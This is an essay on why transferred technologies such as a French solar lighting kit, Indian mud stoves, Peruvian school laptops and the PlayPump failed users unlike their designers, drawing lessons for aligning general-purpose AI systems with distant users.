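# Why technologies fail users unlike their designers, and what AI alignment can learn

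## What does a technology assume about the people who use it?

Technology transfer is the movement of a technology from the setting its makers had in mind to another. Governments, charities and companies have moved cooking stoves, water pumps, school laptops and hospital equipment in this way, often from rich countries to poor ones, and the results range from lasting success to equipment that nobody uses. Researchers who study the failures tend to look at how well a device fits the local electricity supply, the available spare parts, and the skills and wants of the people there. The same question of fit now arises for general-purpose AI systems, meaning chatbots and agents that companies build on large language models and offer to many kinds of people for many tasks. A small number of developers train the models, and people use them in places the developers have never seen.

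Every designer has to guess what users know, what they can pay for, what they are trying to do, and who will help them when something goes wrong. The assumed user is someone who fits all these guesses. A technology's assumptions are really those of its designers, but they persist after the design is finished because they are built into the wiring and code.

### The script and the solar lighting kit

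The sociologist Madeleine Akrich calls these built-in expectations a script, in a chapter of Bijker and Law's 1992 collection *Shaping Technology/Building Society*. She argues that designers form hypotheses about the world their object will enter, assume its future users have "specific tastes, competences, motives, aspirations, political prejudices", and build those assumptions into the object's technical content. Like a film script, the result sets out the roles and the setting in advance. Sometimes the script is obvious from the object, as with a two-handled Angolan hoe made for women who carry a child on their back. Usually it is harder to identify, and real users may reject the role designed for them or invent another.

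Her main example is a solar lighting kit for poor countries, which she followed from its French designers to its users in Africa. An earlier version of the chapter, Akrich's *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* (1987), names the client as AFME, a French government agency set up to promote new energy sources. AFME wanted to meet a need for lighting that well-meaning informants had described as crucial, and to help French makers of solar cells find a market. The designers described the kit to Akrich as a very simple thing consisting of a panel, a battery and a lamp.

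The designers had taken many decisions out of the user's hands, each for a reason. They fixed the length of the wires, because longer wires waste power, and joined the parts with non-standard plugs so that nobody could tamper with the connections. As a result, users struggled to fit the kit to rooms of different sizes. The designers chose sealed batteries so that poor maintenance would not shorten the system's life. Shops outside the capital stocked neither those batteries nor the right fluorescent tubes, and the batteries confused people who knew ordinary ones well (their first question was often when to add water). The kit ran on direct current, because converting it to alternating current would have wasted much of the power. Direct current has a positive and a negative side, but the kit didn't mark them, and a wrong connection could ruin the equipment. So the contractor forbade users to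 call a local electrician, who would know only alternating current, and said he would visit twice a year himself. The designers even left out a separate switch, because people might use it to tamper with the system, so the only switch was on the lamp, normally out of reach.

Solar systems of this kind also had a regulator, which cut the current when the battery ran low. Akrich says designers could instead have given users a meter and let them plan, but did not trust them to put protecting the battery before their own wishes. They could also have built a bigger system, but that cost too much. In French Polynesia, the regulator cut the power while people were watching television in the evening, and they phoned the electrician every time. He grew tired of the calls and wired in a fuse that let them bypass the regulator until morning.

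The choice of customer explains most of the design. The manufacturers had to satisfy AFME, and AFME had to satisfy the governments to which it gave the kits, so the kit had to "work" whatever anybody did to it. The people who used the lights had no say in this. (Whether such designers lack knowledge of distant users or lack a reason to serve them is a separate dispute.) The design allowed only for a docile user, and it shut out the technicians and traders who might have kept the kit working. Akrich makes clear that nobody set out to exclude them. She also admits that the plugs and batteries had meant nothing to her before she left Paris, and that she saw their importance only once she watched people try to live with them.

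Akrich's counter-example suggests that designing for the poor is not enough to make a technology suit them. In rural Senegal, an administration gave small fuel-burning generators to village youth groups, which lent them to members and rented them to other villagers. The metal frame made the generator portable. The fuel tank separated the purchase price, which the administration had paid, from the running cost, which was paid by whoever used the machine that night, so the group could rent it out without meters or elaborate contracts. The makers had built these generators for other people and other climates, yet they fitted village life better than a kit that French engineers had designed for poor countries. Akrich doesn't count how many kits were in use or out of use, so her fieldwork explains how a design can shut people out but not how often it happens.

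### Measuring the gap

In *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, Richard Heeks, who studies information systems at the University of Manchester, attributes the high failure rate of such projects to "design-reality gaps", the mismatches between a system's design and the reality of its local users. Wider gaps make failure more likely. He identifies three risky situations: using one country's design in another, using a private-sector design in a public body, and using a "hard" design, which assumes formal, rational procedures, in an organisation that runs on people and politics.

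*Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail* (Heeks, Mundy and Salazar, 1999) drew the checklist's seven dimensions from cases in health care. In the successful case, ComputerLink connected 26 people with AIDS, living at home, to one another and to an electronic encyclopaedia. Patients used it about 300 times each over six months, and logged in as often between ten at night and three in the morning as between ten and three in the day. It ran on basic computers at $350 a patient, needed one nurse occasionally, and helped patients look for information and talk to each other, which they were already doing. The failure was an expert system for bowel examinations at a British hospital. Technical staff had done most of the thinking behind it. The system produced statistics for which there was little demand, required more powerful computers than the hospital had, and automated judgments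 that the medical staff believed they should make themselves. Heeks and colleagues found a wide gap between designers and users on six of the seven dimensions, even though both were in the same country, and the hospital abandoned the pilot.

*Minding the Design Reality Gap* (Ayoung and Abbott, 2021) scores the gap on each dimension from 0 (no gap) to 10, adds up the scores, and compares the total with bands adapted from Heeks's *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003). For example, suppose a health ministry takes a tablet app for recording medicine stocks, which a software firm wrote for a city hospital, and issues it to a rural clinic with one nurse.

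| Dimension | What the designers assumed | What the clinic is like | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Staff want full stock reports by national drug code | The nurse wants to know what will run out before the next delivery | 4 |
| Technology | Mains power and a steady data connection | Power for a few hours a day, signal on the hill | 8 |
| Processes | Staff scan each item as they hand it out | The nurse totals a paper register in the evening | 6 |
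| Objectives and values | Everyone wants to detect theft | The nurse fears blame for shortages | 5 |
| Staffing and skills | A stock clerk | No clerk | 7 |
| Management | A district officer acts on the reports | A district officer already does this from paper | 2 |
| Other resources (time and money) | No costs after purchase | The nurse pays for data and gives up half an hour a night | 7 |

The total is 39 out of 70. A project scoring 0 to 14 may well succeed. Unless somebody closes the gaps, a project scoring 15 to 28 might partly fail, one scoring 29 to 42 might fail totally or may well partly fail, one scoring 43 to 56 may well fail, and one scoring higher almost certainly will. Suppose the ministry has the app store its entries and send them once a week (technology falls to 3), accepts evening totals instead of scans (processes to 2) and pays for the data (other resources to 4). The score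 drops to 27, which is in the band where a project might partly fail. Accepting evening totals is an example of what Heeks and colleagues call freezing a dimension, which means leaving that part of working life as it was.

The total can mislead because adding the scores treats the dimensions as interchangeable. A clinic with no electricity could score 10 on technology and 0 on everything else, and land in the band for likely success. The scores are also matters of opinion, and people usually give them late. Ayoung and Abbott applied the method to eight government telecentres (public rooms with computers and internet access) in Ghana's Upper East region. Managers, officials, users and the researchers arrived at an average total of 44.8, in the "may well fail" band, when five of the eight had already closed. The details are more informative than the total. Planners had expected villagers to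 come for crop prices, weather and government notices, but most came to send email and print documents. The widest gap was in time and money. The district assemblies that owned the centres were short of funds, and three centres closed over unpaid electricity bills.

Heeks and colleagues point out that a system that matched its surroundings exactly would change nothing, and people introduce systems in order to change something, so a score of zero is not the goal either. The nurse's paper register, for example, has no gap. The scores locate gaps, but Masiero's main complaint in *The Origins of Failure* is that the model does not explain why designers produced a system that did not fit.

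### Four outcomes that people call failure

According to Masiero, Heeks estimated in 2003 that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries failed totally and another 50% failed partially. Partial failure can mean many different outcomes, so it helps to classify failures by what happens to the user.

The nurse may put the tablet in a drawer and carry on with paper. This is non-use, and it is roughly what happened to the British hospital's expert system. Or she may use the tablet gladly until the screen cracks and nobody repairs it, which is breakdown. Breakdown was part of the problem in Ghana, where most of the telecentres still had the computers they had opened with more than a decade earlier.

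Failure is harder to spot when people use a technology but don't benefit from it. The nurse enters her totals every evening, but the medicines arrive no sooner than before. Masiero describes a system for managing ration cards in the Indian state of Kerala, part of a programme that sells subsidised rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene to poor households. Enough people used the system for it to count as a success by the ordinary measures of uptake, but it missed its objectives because its design did not match the programme's purpose.

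In the last outcome, the medicines do arrive sooner, but the nurse has more work. She keeps the paper register because the inspector wants it, copies it into the app at night, and climbs the hill for a signal. When the technology is an AI system, this extra work is called alignment debt.

Each outcome needs its own measurement. Counting active users detects non-use but misses the other three, at least for a while. Repair logs record breakdowns. Detecting use without benefit requires comparing results with and without the system, and researchers would find the nurse on the hill only by asking how people spend their evenings. Heeks and colleagues add a category that overlaps with all of these, replication failure, in which a system works at its pilot site but nobody can repeat the success elsewhere.

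### How a general-purpose AI system acquires its assumed user

A large language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Assumptions about its user build up in stages, and the details vary between developers. The nurse might ask a chatbot what to do for a child with a high fever.

Developers first train a language model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its parameters until it predicts each next fragment well. People who write a lot online therefore have a large influence on the model. Much of the online advice about feverish children is written for parents with a doctor and a pharmacy nearby, so the model is likely to give that advice when a question doesn't suggest other circumstances.

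A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers also pay people to compare answers, and train the model to give the kind of answer these raters prefer. Other models now do part of this grading, following instructions that people write. A rater reads an answer on a screen but doesn't have to treat a child with it, and she may never have seen a clinic that has no laboratory.

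Developers also write rules for when a model should refuse, how cautious it should be, and whose claims it should accept. A rule that medical answers should end in a referral to a professional probably protects many people. But a developer who writes that rule assumes that the user is not a medical professional and is able to see one.

Which faults people notice in a model depends on the test sets. Before a release, developers run the model on fixed collections of questions and compare its scores with the previous version's. If the medical questions come from English-language licensing exams, scores can rise for years without anyone learning whether the answers have improved for a nurse who mixes two languages and has only four drugs in stock.

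Finally, someone makes the model into a product, with a default language, a usual length of answer, a monthly price, a need for a steady connection, and often a block of hidden instructions that precedes every conversation. The developer sets some of these defaults, and the deployer, the organisation that builds the model into a service for particular users, sets others. These defaults are the part of an AI system most like the plugs and the missing switch of the lighting kit, because someone chose them for a reason and could change them.

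Nobody chose or recorded the assumptions a model picks up from its training text, such as that the person with the feverish child lives near a pharmacy. Akrich could lay the kit out on a table, and she still missed what mattered until she saw it in use. A model offers much less to inspect, so its developers depend even more on contact with real users. They tend to lack that contact in the many unobserved contexts, which are settings of use they had no data on and no direct experience of when they built and tested the system.

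### Alignment, and what separates AI from a pump

Alignment here means how far an AI system serves its users' aims and interests, within limits that protect others. AI researchers often use the word to mean whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended. A system could do exactly what its developers wanted and still serve the nurse badly, if they had somebody else in mind. A user's aims and interests can also differ. The nurse may want a quick answer, but it is in her interest to hear that the dose she proposes is too high for the child's weight. The limits protect people like the child, who has no say in the conversation. Alignment in this sense is a matter of degree and always concerns particular users, so good results with one population may not carry over to another.

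Three differences between such a system and a pump or a stove might change what we can learn from the history of technology transfer. These are still assumptions, and each could turn out to be weaker than it sounds.

Users can instruct an AI system in words. The nurse can type that there is no doctor within a day's travel, whereas no one could tell the lighting kit that the room was long. In principle, she rewrites part of the script every time she uses the system. That works only if she realises that the fact matters, can put it in a language the model handles well, and gets an answer that takes it into account.

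The developer can also change the system centrally, for everyone at once. A fault in a pump needs a mechanic at every well, and a fault in a hosted model may need a single update. The same update can undo a way of working that users had built around the old version, and there is no village electrician with a fuse to hold it off until morning. (Someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model escapes this, and loses the automatic repairs.)

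The system also has no single use. A pump designer can visit a well, measure its depth and ask who will carry the water, but nobody can list all the uses of a chatbot, or all the conditions to check. Even the seven-dimension score requires a specific design to compare with a specific reality. The Senegalese generators suggest that the lack of a single use may not be a handicap. Youth groups used them for village festivities, although the generators had no script for that. People could buy the fuel, and each borrower could tell from the tank what the evening had cost. Users have no comparable way to tell from a model's answers whose circumstances they fit.

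## What went wrong with the stoves, the laptops and the playground pump?

Akrich did not count the failed lighting kits. Other researchers have counted, or at least inspected, failures in three better-known cases: a cleaner mud stove in the Indian state of Orissa, a children's laptop in Peru, and a water pump in southern Africa powered by children playing on a roundabout. Economists ran randomised trials of the stove and the laptop. The pump is the most famous failure of the three, but the evidence on it deserves less confidence because it comes from evaluators who visited sites and asked questions.

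### The stove in Orissa

About a third of the world's people cook with solid fuels such as wood and dung, and the smoke harms them. In the 1980s and 1990s the Indian government subsidised 32 million improved stoves, many of which lasted less than two years. *Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) followed a later attempt for four years. Gram Vikas, a prize-winning local charity, had raised the money to build stoves for about 15,000 households.

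The new stove was made mostly of mud, like the traditional kind, but it enclosed the fire and had a chimney and openings for two pots. It cost about $12.50. The household paid about 75 cents, supplied the mud and helped build the stove. In laboratory tests, the new stove burned less wood and let less smoke into the room than a traditional one.

Those results depended on the cook clearing the chimney regularly, filling cracks in the mud and setting the pots properly over the openings. When she used only one pot, she also had to cover the other hole to stop smoke escaping through it. Gram Vikas knew this and ran training sessions. In each village it also paid someone who used the stove well to help the neighbours and report breakages. About 86% of the first households to get a stove said they had received some training.

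The charity could not build all the stoves at once, which made an experiment possible. In each of 44 villages, with 2,575 households in all, a public lottery decided which third of the households would get stoves first, which third about two years later, and which third at the end. Because the lottery was random, any later difference between winners and losers should come from the offer of a stove. The researchers asked what people had cooked and on which stove, checked the stoves' condition, and measured carbon monoxide in people's breath, which shows how much smoke they have recently inhaled. The table compares winners with households that had not yet won.

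| Year after construction | Share owning the new stove (percentage points) | Meals a week on a clean stove in good condition | Carbon monoxide in the main cook's breath (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +65 | +3.5 | −0.53 |
| 2 | +67 | +3.6 | −0.17 |
| 3 | +44 | +1.8 | +0.07 |
| 4 | +72 | +4.0 | +0.10 |

Households cooked about 14 meals a week, so even in the good years they did most of their cooking on the old stove. Carbon monoxide fell by about 7.5% in the first year, a drop barely distinguishable from chance. Children's exposure showed no clear change in any year.

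Hanna and colleagues blame the fading effect on declining use and poor upkeep. Declining use fits year three, but it fits years two and four less well. Winners cooked slightly more on good stoves in year two than in year one, and more still in year four, after Gram Vikas had repaired and rebuilt many of the stoves. Yet smoke exposure did not improve again in either year. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the first year's in either year, so I would not rely much on this pattern, but it leaves room for other explanations, such as dirty chimneys and uncovered holes. Only about 60% of people with a stove in good condition said they used and cleaned it properly, and people tend to overstate how well they do such things.

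The researchers also tested lung function and blood pressure and recorded coughs, birth weights and infant deaths. Winning made no detectable difference to any of these. Of 30 health estimates, three met a loose standard of statistical significance, about as many as chance would produce, and all three pointed towards worse health. Winners used as much wood per meal as everyone else and spent as long cooking. They made about 2.4 more stove repairs a year than the usual five or so, which took them an extra half-hour.

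If the researchers had stopped after a year, as several earlier stove trials did, they would have reported less smoke and projected that the gain would continue. Asking people whether they liked the stove would not have helped, since 89% of owners said in the final survey that they would recommend it, mostly because it gave off less smoke or needed less fuel. Hanna and colleagues suspect people were being polite to visitors they associated with the charity.

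### Did households undervalue the stove, or did it suit them badly?

In the working-paper version of the study, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2012) attributed the gap between laboratory and village results to households' "revealed low valuation" of the stoves, meaning that people showed how little they valued the stoves by neglecting them. J-PAL's *Cooking Stoves, Indoor Air Pollution, and Respiratory Health in India*, a summary from the research network to which all three economists belong, presents this explanation as settled fact. By 2016 the economists were more cautious. They still thought that people's beliefs about the health benefits mattered a great deal, and cited other studies in which poor households would pay little for clean water or clean stoves. But they conceded that their experiment could not show whether people had neglected a good stove or given up on a poor one.

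Some of their own data suggest that the stove suited these households poorly. In the first year, about 28% of the households that turned the stove down found it inconvenient, because the kitchen was too small or the stove was the wrong size for the family. Among households that did not build or rebuild one, the share that had destroyed their stove rose from 2% in the first year to 32% in the fourth, presumably because they wanted the space back. Before the trial, people cooked more than half their meals in the open air, where a chimney helps less. This is weaker evidence, because open fires expose cooks to a lot of smoke outdoors too, and the stove did no better in households that had cooked indoors. In a smaller trial in Senegal, which Hanna and colleagues also discuss, households still cooked about 71% of their meals on a different improved stove after a year. So poor households do not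 reject improved stoves as such, though the researchers' follow-up visits in Senegal may have encouraged people to use them.

A trial in Guatemala complicates both explanations. Its stove cost $100 to $150, and fieldworkers inspected every stove weekly and arranged repairs. Exposure to carbon monoxide fell by about 60% for women and 50% for children. Yet the women's lung function did not improve, and doctors did not diagnose significantly fewer cases of pneumonia in the children. Other results were mixed, though sore eyes became less common. If a far better stove with near-ideal maintenance did so little for people's lungs, an Orissa cook who decided that the chimney wasn't worth cleaning may have been right.

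Irregular use doesn't explain the whole difference between the two trials either. Hanna and colleagues estimate that if Orissa households had cooked every meal on a good stove, children's carbon monoxide would have fallen by about 18%, well short of Guatemala's 50%. The rest of the difference must come from bad upkeep, incorrect use or the stove itself.

"Low valuation" and "poor fit" are also hard to separate in principle, because how much people value a stove depends partly on how well it suits them. Offering stoves at randomly chosen prices could show whether people who were willing to pay more looked after them better and benefited more, but Gram Vikas's programme didn't allow for that. The trial supports the conclusion that, for most households, the stove's daily trouble outweighed any benefit they could see. It doesn't show that they cared too little about their health.

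### Ten years of laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child, a non-profit that grew out of the MIT Media Lab, designed a cheap, tough laptop for schoolchildren in poor countries. Its founders expected children to learn a great deal by exploring it on their own. Peru's government began putting the laptops into rural primary schools on a large scale in 2009.

Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, used a randomised evaluation covering 531 of these schools. They followed test results and children's progress from grade to grade for ten years, mostly through records the education system already kept. They tracked schools to see how successive groups of pupils did where laptops had been provided, and also followed individual children into secondary school and, in some cases, university.

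The schools with laptops did not get significantly better academic results. There was some evidence that their pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. When the researchers tracked individual children, they found no significant effect on finishing primary or secondary school, secondary school results, or going to university. The children became better at using computers, but their broader cognitive skills did not improve.

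*Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reported significant negative effects on completing both primary and secondary school on time. The published 2025 version reports only "some evidence" of a negative effect on grade progression at the school level. These outcomes differ slightly, since a child can finish late and still finish, so the two versions may not contradict each other outright. Still, the published version gives less support to the claim that laptops held children back. Both versions report that the laptops did not raise achievement.

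Teachers probably explain part of this. They received some training, but their digital skills did not improve, and they made little use of technology in class. Cueto and colleagues conclude that the programme needed more support for teaching. That is plausible, but their trial compared schools with more and fewer computers. It had no group of schools whose teachers got much better support, so the trial did not measure how much such support would have achieved.

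Whether the laptop programme failed depends on its aim. A ministry that had promised only better computer skills could have declared success. The programme failed to improve schooling in general, but nobody could have seen that from inside a classroom.

### The playground pump

The PlayPump was meant to relieve shortages of both water and play equipment. Children spin a roundabout, which pumps water from a borehole into a 2,500-litre tank on a stand seven metres high, and people draw the water from a tap. Billboards cover the tank's four sides. Two carry advertisements, which were supposed to pay for repairs, and two carry health messages. The South African company Roundabout Outdoor developed the system and won a World Bank prize in 2000. In 2006 American public and private donors announced $16.4 million towards a plan to install 4,000 pumps and bring water to ten million people by 2010.

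The playground pump's design relied on children who would play for hours every day, advertisers who would pay to reach remote villages, and users who could reach a repair team by telephone. With 4,000 pumps for ten million people, each pump would have to serve 2,500. Even ten hours of non-stop spinning at the advertised best rate of 1,400 litres an hour would give each person less than six litres a day.

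Pumps in the field fell short of that rate. In UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump® Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007), people in Mozambique reported that filling the tank took about four hours of continuous pumping, or about 625 litres an hour. Much of the trouble is the physical effort required. Lifting 1,400 litres an hour from 40 metres underground to the top of a seven-metre stand takes about 180 watts before friction losses, which is more than one adult can keep up for hours. The roundabout also resists on every turn as the pump begins its upward stroke, whereas an ordinary one coasts after a push. Primary-school children told UNICEF that they tired quickly.

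*Evaluation of the PlayPumps installed in Mozambique* (Erpf and Obiols, 2008) examined the same question for the Swiss consultancy Skat, when Mozambique had about 100 of the pumps. Stanford Biodesign's *PlayPumps International* (2012) quotes its findings at length. At most schools the evaluators visited, children often sat on the roundabout and chatted. When the evaluators walked towards it, the children rushed over and spun it very fast, as if someone had told them to. Users said collecting water now took 114 minutes, up from 47. An aid worker in Malawi did a cruder test by filming a man filling a 20-litre bucket. It took him 3 minutes 27 seconds with a PlayPump and 28 seconds with a hand pump.

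When children weren't there, women turned the wheel. Some women in South Africa and Mozambique told UNICEF they did not mind, though in Mozambique they felt embarrassed when passers-by could not tell that they were pumping water. Every woman UNICEF interviewed in Zambia disliked it, and at one site adults paid children to play on the wheel. Skat's evaluators noticed that women no longer helped one another as they had at the hand pump, a loss that a flow meter would not record. Each woman now pumped just enough for her own can, and people too old, ill or pregnant to push the wheel could go without.

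Many of these communities had not asked for a PlayPump. The company often put it on an existing borehole in place of a hand pump. At 63% of the Zambian sites, users told UNICEF that nobody had consulted them properly or offered them a choice, and that they preferred their old pump. Skat's evaluators found no sign of consultation in Mozambique either. The UNICEF figure needs some caution because the evaluators probably saw only eight pumps in Zambia, or not many more. Every percentage given for Zambia (25, 38, 63 and 75) is a multiple of one eighth, rounded to a whole number.

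To get a pump repaired, users rang or texted Roundabout Outdoor in Johannesburg, which then contacted a local team responsible for about 100 pumps. In Mozambique, about 60% of the communities UNICEF visited said that the repairers came promptly. In Zambia, three-quarters of the pumps carried no contact details, a quarter needed some repair, and one school had waited five months for someone to mend a tap. Three-quarters of the Zambian tanks had no advertisements on them, so it is unclear where the money for repairs would have come from.

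UNICEF's evaluators still praised the pump as innovative and robust, and said it broke down less often than the common hand pumps. The distance between borehole and tap made contamination unlikely. Children in places with no playground got one, and the tank was a good place for messages about HIV and hygiene. The evaluators thought that the technology needed only minor modifications, but that PlayPumps International, the fundraising body, urgently needed to revise how it was introducing the pump. Their judgment of the technology seems too favorable, because they also recommended installing it only at schools and similar institutions, which amounts to saying that it did not suit villages.

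Users knew about the problems long before the public did. Save the Children had helped install dozens of the pumps in Mozambique, and its country director told the reporter Amy Costello, for FRONTLINE/World's *Southern Africa*, that it received complaints "pretty much right after installation". Costello had helped make the pump famous with an admiring report in 2005. When she returned, she found women who had gone six months without water from their PlayPump. The Mozambican government had commissioned a report, apparently the Skat evaluation, but never released it. It described pumps out of action for up to 17 months. UNICEF's evaluation was circulating among the main funders, but the fundraising continued, and the campaign ended only in late 2009.

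Early publicity had claimed more than the evidence supported. UN News' *Carousels will pump drinking water in Mozambique through new UN project* (2005) described the concept as already "hugely successful in South Africa and Swaziland". But in the same month IFC (2005), the World Bank's private-sector arm, announced that installations in Swaziland would start later that year. The UN story covered the opening of Mozambique's first PlayPump, at a primary school in Intaca. Costello also went back to that school and saw children trying to suck water from the tap, as she recalls in FRONTLINE/World's *Interview With Amy Costello*.

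In PlayPumps' *FAQ'S*, the makers say they still install the pump, but now only in South Africa, at primary schools whose borehole has no working pump, and only after someone in charge has signed an acceptance form. Most of these rules match what UNICEF recommended in 2007. The makers put the pump's maximum rate at about 1,000 litres an hour.

### What the three cases share

The stove reduced smoke for a while, the laptops taught children to use computers, and the PlayPump raised water. But each device depended on people continuing to put in effort after the installers left. Cooks had to clean chimneys, teachers had to build lessons around the laptops, and children had to keep spinning the pump's roundabout. The people who demonstrated or tested a device sometimes supplied or prompted that effort without meaning to. Weekly inspections kept the Guatemalan stoves in order, and children started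 spinning the roundabout when a visitor arrived with a camera.

Consultation and training may be necessary for a technology transfer to succeed, but they aren't enough if the device's benefits are too small for the trouble it causes. The PlayPump supports the case for asking people what they want and training them properly. But in Orissa, Gram Vikas worked in villages that had agreed to take part, used local materials, trained nearly everyone and paid local helpers, and people still did most of their cooking on the old stoves.

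The cases differ most in what happened to the old technology. An Orissa household that disliked its new stove lost some mud, a little money and half an hour a year, and went on cooking as before. Peruvian schools kept their teachers and lessons. But when a PlayPump replaced a village's hand pump, a broken wheel left the village without water. The Mozambican women in Costello's report eventually got their hand pumps back, as they had been asking. Equally mistaken assumptions can do far more harm when the new design replaces something people relied on.

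Ralph Borland, in Press Portal's *Fluid or Frozen*, adds that the PlayPump's appeal to donors stopped it from improving. Its makers could not give up the roundabout, however badly it worked as a pump handle, because the image of children playing on it attracted donations. He contrasts it with the Zimbabwe Bush Pump, a hand pump that engineers kept revising as they watched people use it. The stove and laptop studies offer little evidence on whether fundraising had the same effect on those projects.

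### Famous failures are not a random sample

People remember the PlayPump because a First Lady announced its funding and the rapper Jay-Z raised money for it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want charity to follow evidence, calls it "perhaps the best-known example of ineffective altruism". A less publicized pump that failed just as badly would probably be recorded only in a project file.

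Retellings have also exaggerated the failure. UNICEF reported that users at 63% of the Zambian sites wanted their old pumps back, but Stanford Biodesign gives the figure as 63% of all users surveyed. No independent observer has visited most PlayPumps. Trevor Field, who founded Roundabout Outdoor, told Costello that the problems were limited to about 40 sites in Mozambique, out of some 1,500 across Africa. That number looks too low, since FRONTLINE/World reports that evaluators in Mozambique found no stored water at any of the 100 pumps they visited. But over 90% of the pumps in 2007 were in South Africa. A charity that had paid for more than 615 pumps, all at schools with at least 350 pupils, reported only good results, though it has an interest in saying so. Costello thinks that hundreds of the pumps may be working as advertised and that nobody can know without going to look.

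Successes in the same field attract much less notice. MCC's *Increasing access to safer water in rural Mozambique* (2014) describes a $12.9 million programme in which an American government aid agency paid for hand pumps in rural communities. The evaluation found that the water was safer and that people saved time. Few people outside the aid business have probably heard of the programme, though its budget was not far below the $16.4 million announced for the PlayPump, which was also meant for Mozambique, among other countries.

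The randomised lottery in Orissa reliably measured what this stove did for these households. It doesn't show how stove programmes usually turn out, and Gram Vikas was a better organisation than most. The three cases in this section are also a biased sample, because they were chosen for having failed.

Studying only failed projects limits what anyone can learn about causes. Suppose an evaluator finds that 80 of 100 failed pump projects never consulted the villagers. Lack of consultation looks like the cause. But if 80 of 100 successful projects also skipped it, consultation made no difference to the outcome, and the evaluator can't find that out without visiting pumps that work.

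## Did the designers lack knowledge of distant users, or a reason to serve them?

The engineers who designed the French lighting kit did not know which parts local shops stocked. They also had little to gain from finding out, because their customer was a French agency. Ignorance and weak incentives often occur together, and either could explain a design that doesn't fit.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If designers lack knowledge, they need to spend time where people use the technology. If they lack a reason to care, a better description of the users will change little unless someone changes who pays the designers or who judges their work. Most failures could fit either explanation, but a study of factory machines and a study of ration cards come fairly close to separating them. In the factories the designers had every reason to succeed, and in the ration-card case they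 knew what the problem was.

### Sticky information and the yellow circuit boards

In a 1994 paper, Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, defined the "stickiness" of a piece of information as the extra cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person there can use. The cost depends on the recipient as well as the information. A cook who knows that her largest pot tips over on a two-hole stove could show a neighbour in a minute. A stove engineer might need a day's travel and a few meals in her kitchen to learn the same thing, and he would first have to suspect that pots were worth asking about.

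*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) traced problems with two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One machine inspected tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. Designers and users worked for the same company, which would bear the cost if the machines failed. Even so, users found 27 problems serious enough to repair, 22 of which surprised both designers and users. For each surprise, the researchers asked where the information that could have prevented it was during the design work.

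| Where the information was | Surprises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the factory, unknown to the designers | 5 | Some boards were yellow, and the machine's camera could not see the metal patterns against yellow |
| In the design lab, where nobody saw that it mattered | 10 | Mounds of solder paste pushed components sideways, but the lab had tested with adhesive tape |
| Nowhere yet, because users created it later | 5 | Operators came to rely on an obscure menu command for small adjustments and wanted it within easy reach |
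| Nowhere yet, because other engineers created it later | 2 | A thinner coating on the boards let the inspection laser shine through to the metal underneath |

The yellow boards show how easily a fact known to users can fail to reach designers. Factory staff had sent the designers sample boards, which happened to be green. The staff knew that the colour varied but didn't know the designers would care, and the designers never thought to ask. Colour didn't matter until the designers chose a camera and lighting that didn't work with yellow boards. A questionnaire written before that choice would have needed to cover every property of a circuit board, including its weight, flexibility and resonant frequency.

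In only five of the 22 surprises did the designers lack facts that already existed about the users' situation. In ten they had the facts, and in seven the facts did not exist yet. The study therefore supports the knowledge explanation, but it gives little reason to expect that collecting more data would fix the problem. The designers mostly lacked experience of the machine at work in the factory. Most of the clashes that already existed came to light within a month of its arrival there.

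*The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997) studies how engineers diagnosed the same 27 problems. The engineers understood only two of them without looking at something directly. They moved between lab and factory 61 times, driving two to three hours each time, and on 87% of these visits they mainly observed or tested things rather than talking the problem through. In one case, users complained that the placing machine was drifting. The engineer decided over the phone that they must be programming it wrongly, though they assured him they weren't. When he finally went to the factory, he immediately noticed that two screws on the camera head had come loose. Only he knew what this meant, though anyone there could have seen the screws.

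This is a small study of one company, based largely on people's memories, and it counts only problems that somebody eventually diagnosed. Both machines ended up working well. The study still shows that a shared employer and a strong interest in success do not prevent surprises.

Incentives matter even here, because how much designers know depends partly on how much they choose to spend on finding out. The lab tested with tape because using real solder would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. Von Hippel and Tyre point out that designers spend more on anticipating faults when failure would be more serious, as with nuclear power plants. The computer company had good reason to pay for 61 trips, but the makers of a lighting kit had little reason to pay for visits to their customer in Paris.

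### The rootworm and the stalk borer

In agriculture, the needs of distant users are often well known. The western corn rootworm cost American farmers about $1 billion a year before companies developed genetically modified maize to resist it. The maize stalk borer destroys an estimated 10% of Kenya's maize every year, and scientists know it well. Many modified varieties produce toxins that act on particular insects, so a plant that kills one pest may do little to another. According to CGIAR, a network of publicly funded crop-research centres, the large biotechnology companies worked on resistance to the rootworm but not to the stalk borer.

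The economists Moscona and Sastry (2025) estimate in *Inappropriate Technology* that such mismatches explain 15 to 20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. The other figures here come from an earlier version, Moscona and Sastry (2022), which sets out the steps behind an estimate of this kind.

They began with a database of 4,951 pests and diseases, which records where each one lives and which crops it attacks. For every crop and every pair of countries, they calculated

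mismatch = 1 − (pests the countries share) ÷ √(pests in country A × pests in country B).

Suppose maize has 16 pests in one country and 25 in another, with 10 in common. The square root of 16 × 25 is 20, so the mismatch is 1 − 10/20, or 0.5. The score ranges from 0 for countries with identical pests to 1 for countries that share none. It differs by crop. India's wheat pests resemble America's slightly more than Brazil's do, but its sugarcane pests resemble America's much less than Brazil's do.

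Next they searched agricultural patents for the pests' scientific names. Inventors in an average country had produced 1.7 patents for each pest found there and 0.1 for each pest that wasn't. Worldwide, pests found only in the United States averaged 42.1 patents each, compared with 1.9 for those found only in India and 1.0 for those found only in Brazil. The neglect of the stalk borer fits this general pattern.

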